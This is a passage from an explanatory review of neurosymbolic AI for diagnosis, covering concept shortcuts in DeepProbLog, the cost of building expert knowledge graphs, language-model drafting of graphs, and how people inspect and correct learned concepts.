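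They also tested DeepProbLog on photographs of real traffic, where it had to choose one of four driving actions based on 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Adding concept labels raised concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered action F1 from 71.4% to 68.2%. A developer who chose between the two versions by action F1 would therefore have picked the one that identified the concepts less well.

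A shortcut does no harm when only the right action in familiar conditions is needed, but it matters a great deal for a diagnosis. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights, and that has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. It stops correctly for pedestrians but gives a red light as the reason. An ambulance that reuses the same concepts, and may pass red lights in an emergency, will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

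### The cost of writing the knowledge down

Atzmueller and colleagues call acquiring knowledge "often costly", but give no figures. *Knowledge Representation and Engineering for Smart Diagnosis of Cyber Physical Systems* gives an example of the work involved, from a project with the manufacturers Canon and Philips to help service engineers find faults in complex equipment. Naghdi Pour, Kruit and colleagues built the top level of their ontology by hand, after regular interviews at both companies.

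No single source contained all the knowledge needed to build the ontology. Parts lists describe how a machine fits together, but not how it fails. Engineers' logbooks describe real repairs, but an entry may say only "done". Some of the knowledge exists only in the experts' heads. The ontology contains simple links from cause to problem, so it can't yet express a fault that occurs only when two things happen together or when the air is humid.

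The graph needs further work after it is built. Bohne and colleagues expect that expert knowledge will usually remain incomplete, partly because manufacturers keep introducing new models. They propose adding one use case at a time and letting experts correct each other's entries. Their system records unsuccessful diagnoses, but it can't yet learn from them automatically.

Language models could reduce this work. Naghdi Pour and colleagues used them, along with older text-processing methods, to extract facts from documents, and they hope language models will let people build such graphs with minimal effort. They don't report how many extracted facts were wrong or how many facts the models missed, so we can't tell from their project how much checking would remain.

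Suppose a language model drafts a graph in which 95% of the links are correct, but which contains only 80% of the links it should. An expert who reviews the draft can delete the wrong links but can't find the missing ones just by reading it. If a diagnosis depends on a chain of four links, and the gaps are independent, the whole chain is present only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. A test of a drafted graph should therefore check both the statements it contains and whether it can explain known faults that it ought to cover.

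### Can people inspect and correct it?

Defenders of explicit knowledge can reply that people can at least inspect its mistakes. An expert can read the statement that a pump affects a valve, disagree with it and delete it. Correcting a neural network this way is much harder, because what it has learned is spread across millions of parameters. Bohne and colleagues provide a web interface for such corrections, and their system stores each diagnosis with the checks that led to it. Explicit knowledge also makes experiments easier. Klein and colleagues could switch their constraints on and off, or delete particular links, and measure the effect.

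This advantage applies only to what the experts wrote down. In the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, every rule is correct. The mistake is in the connection the network learned between the picture and the symbol "red light", and no rule describes that connection. The readable name can even make the mistake harder to notice, because people assume that a symbol called "red light" refers to red lights.

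People can inspect that connection too, but they need labelled examples. If a network has swapped the meanings of whole groups of digits, checking ten of its readings by hand would almost certainly reveal it. Rare concepts take more labelling, because if a concept appears in one photograph in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would contain only about three examples.

The labels need checking as well. In the traffic photographs, annotators often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present. Even with concept labels, every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict that those concepts were absent.
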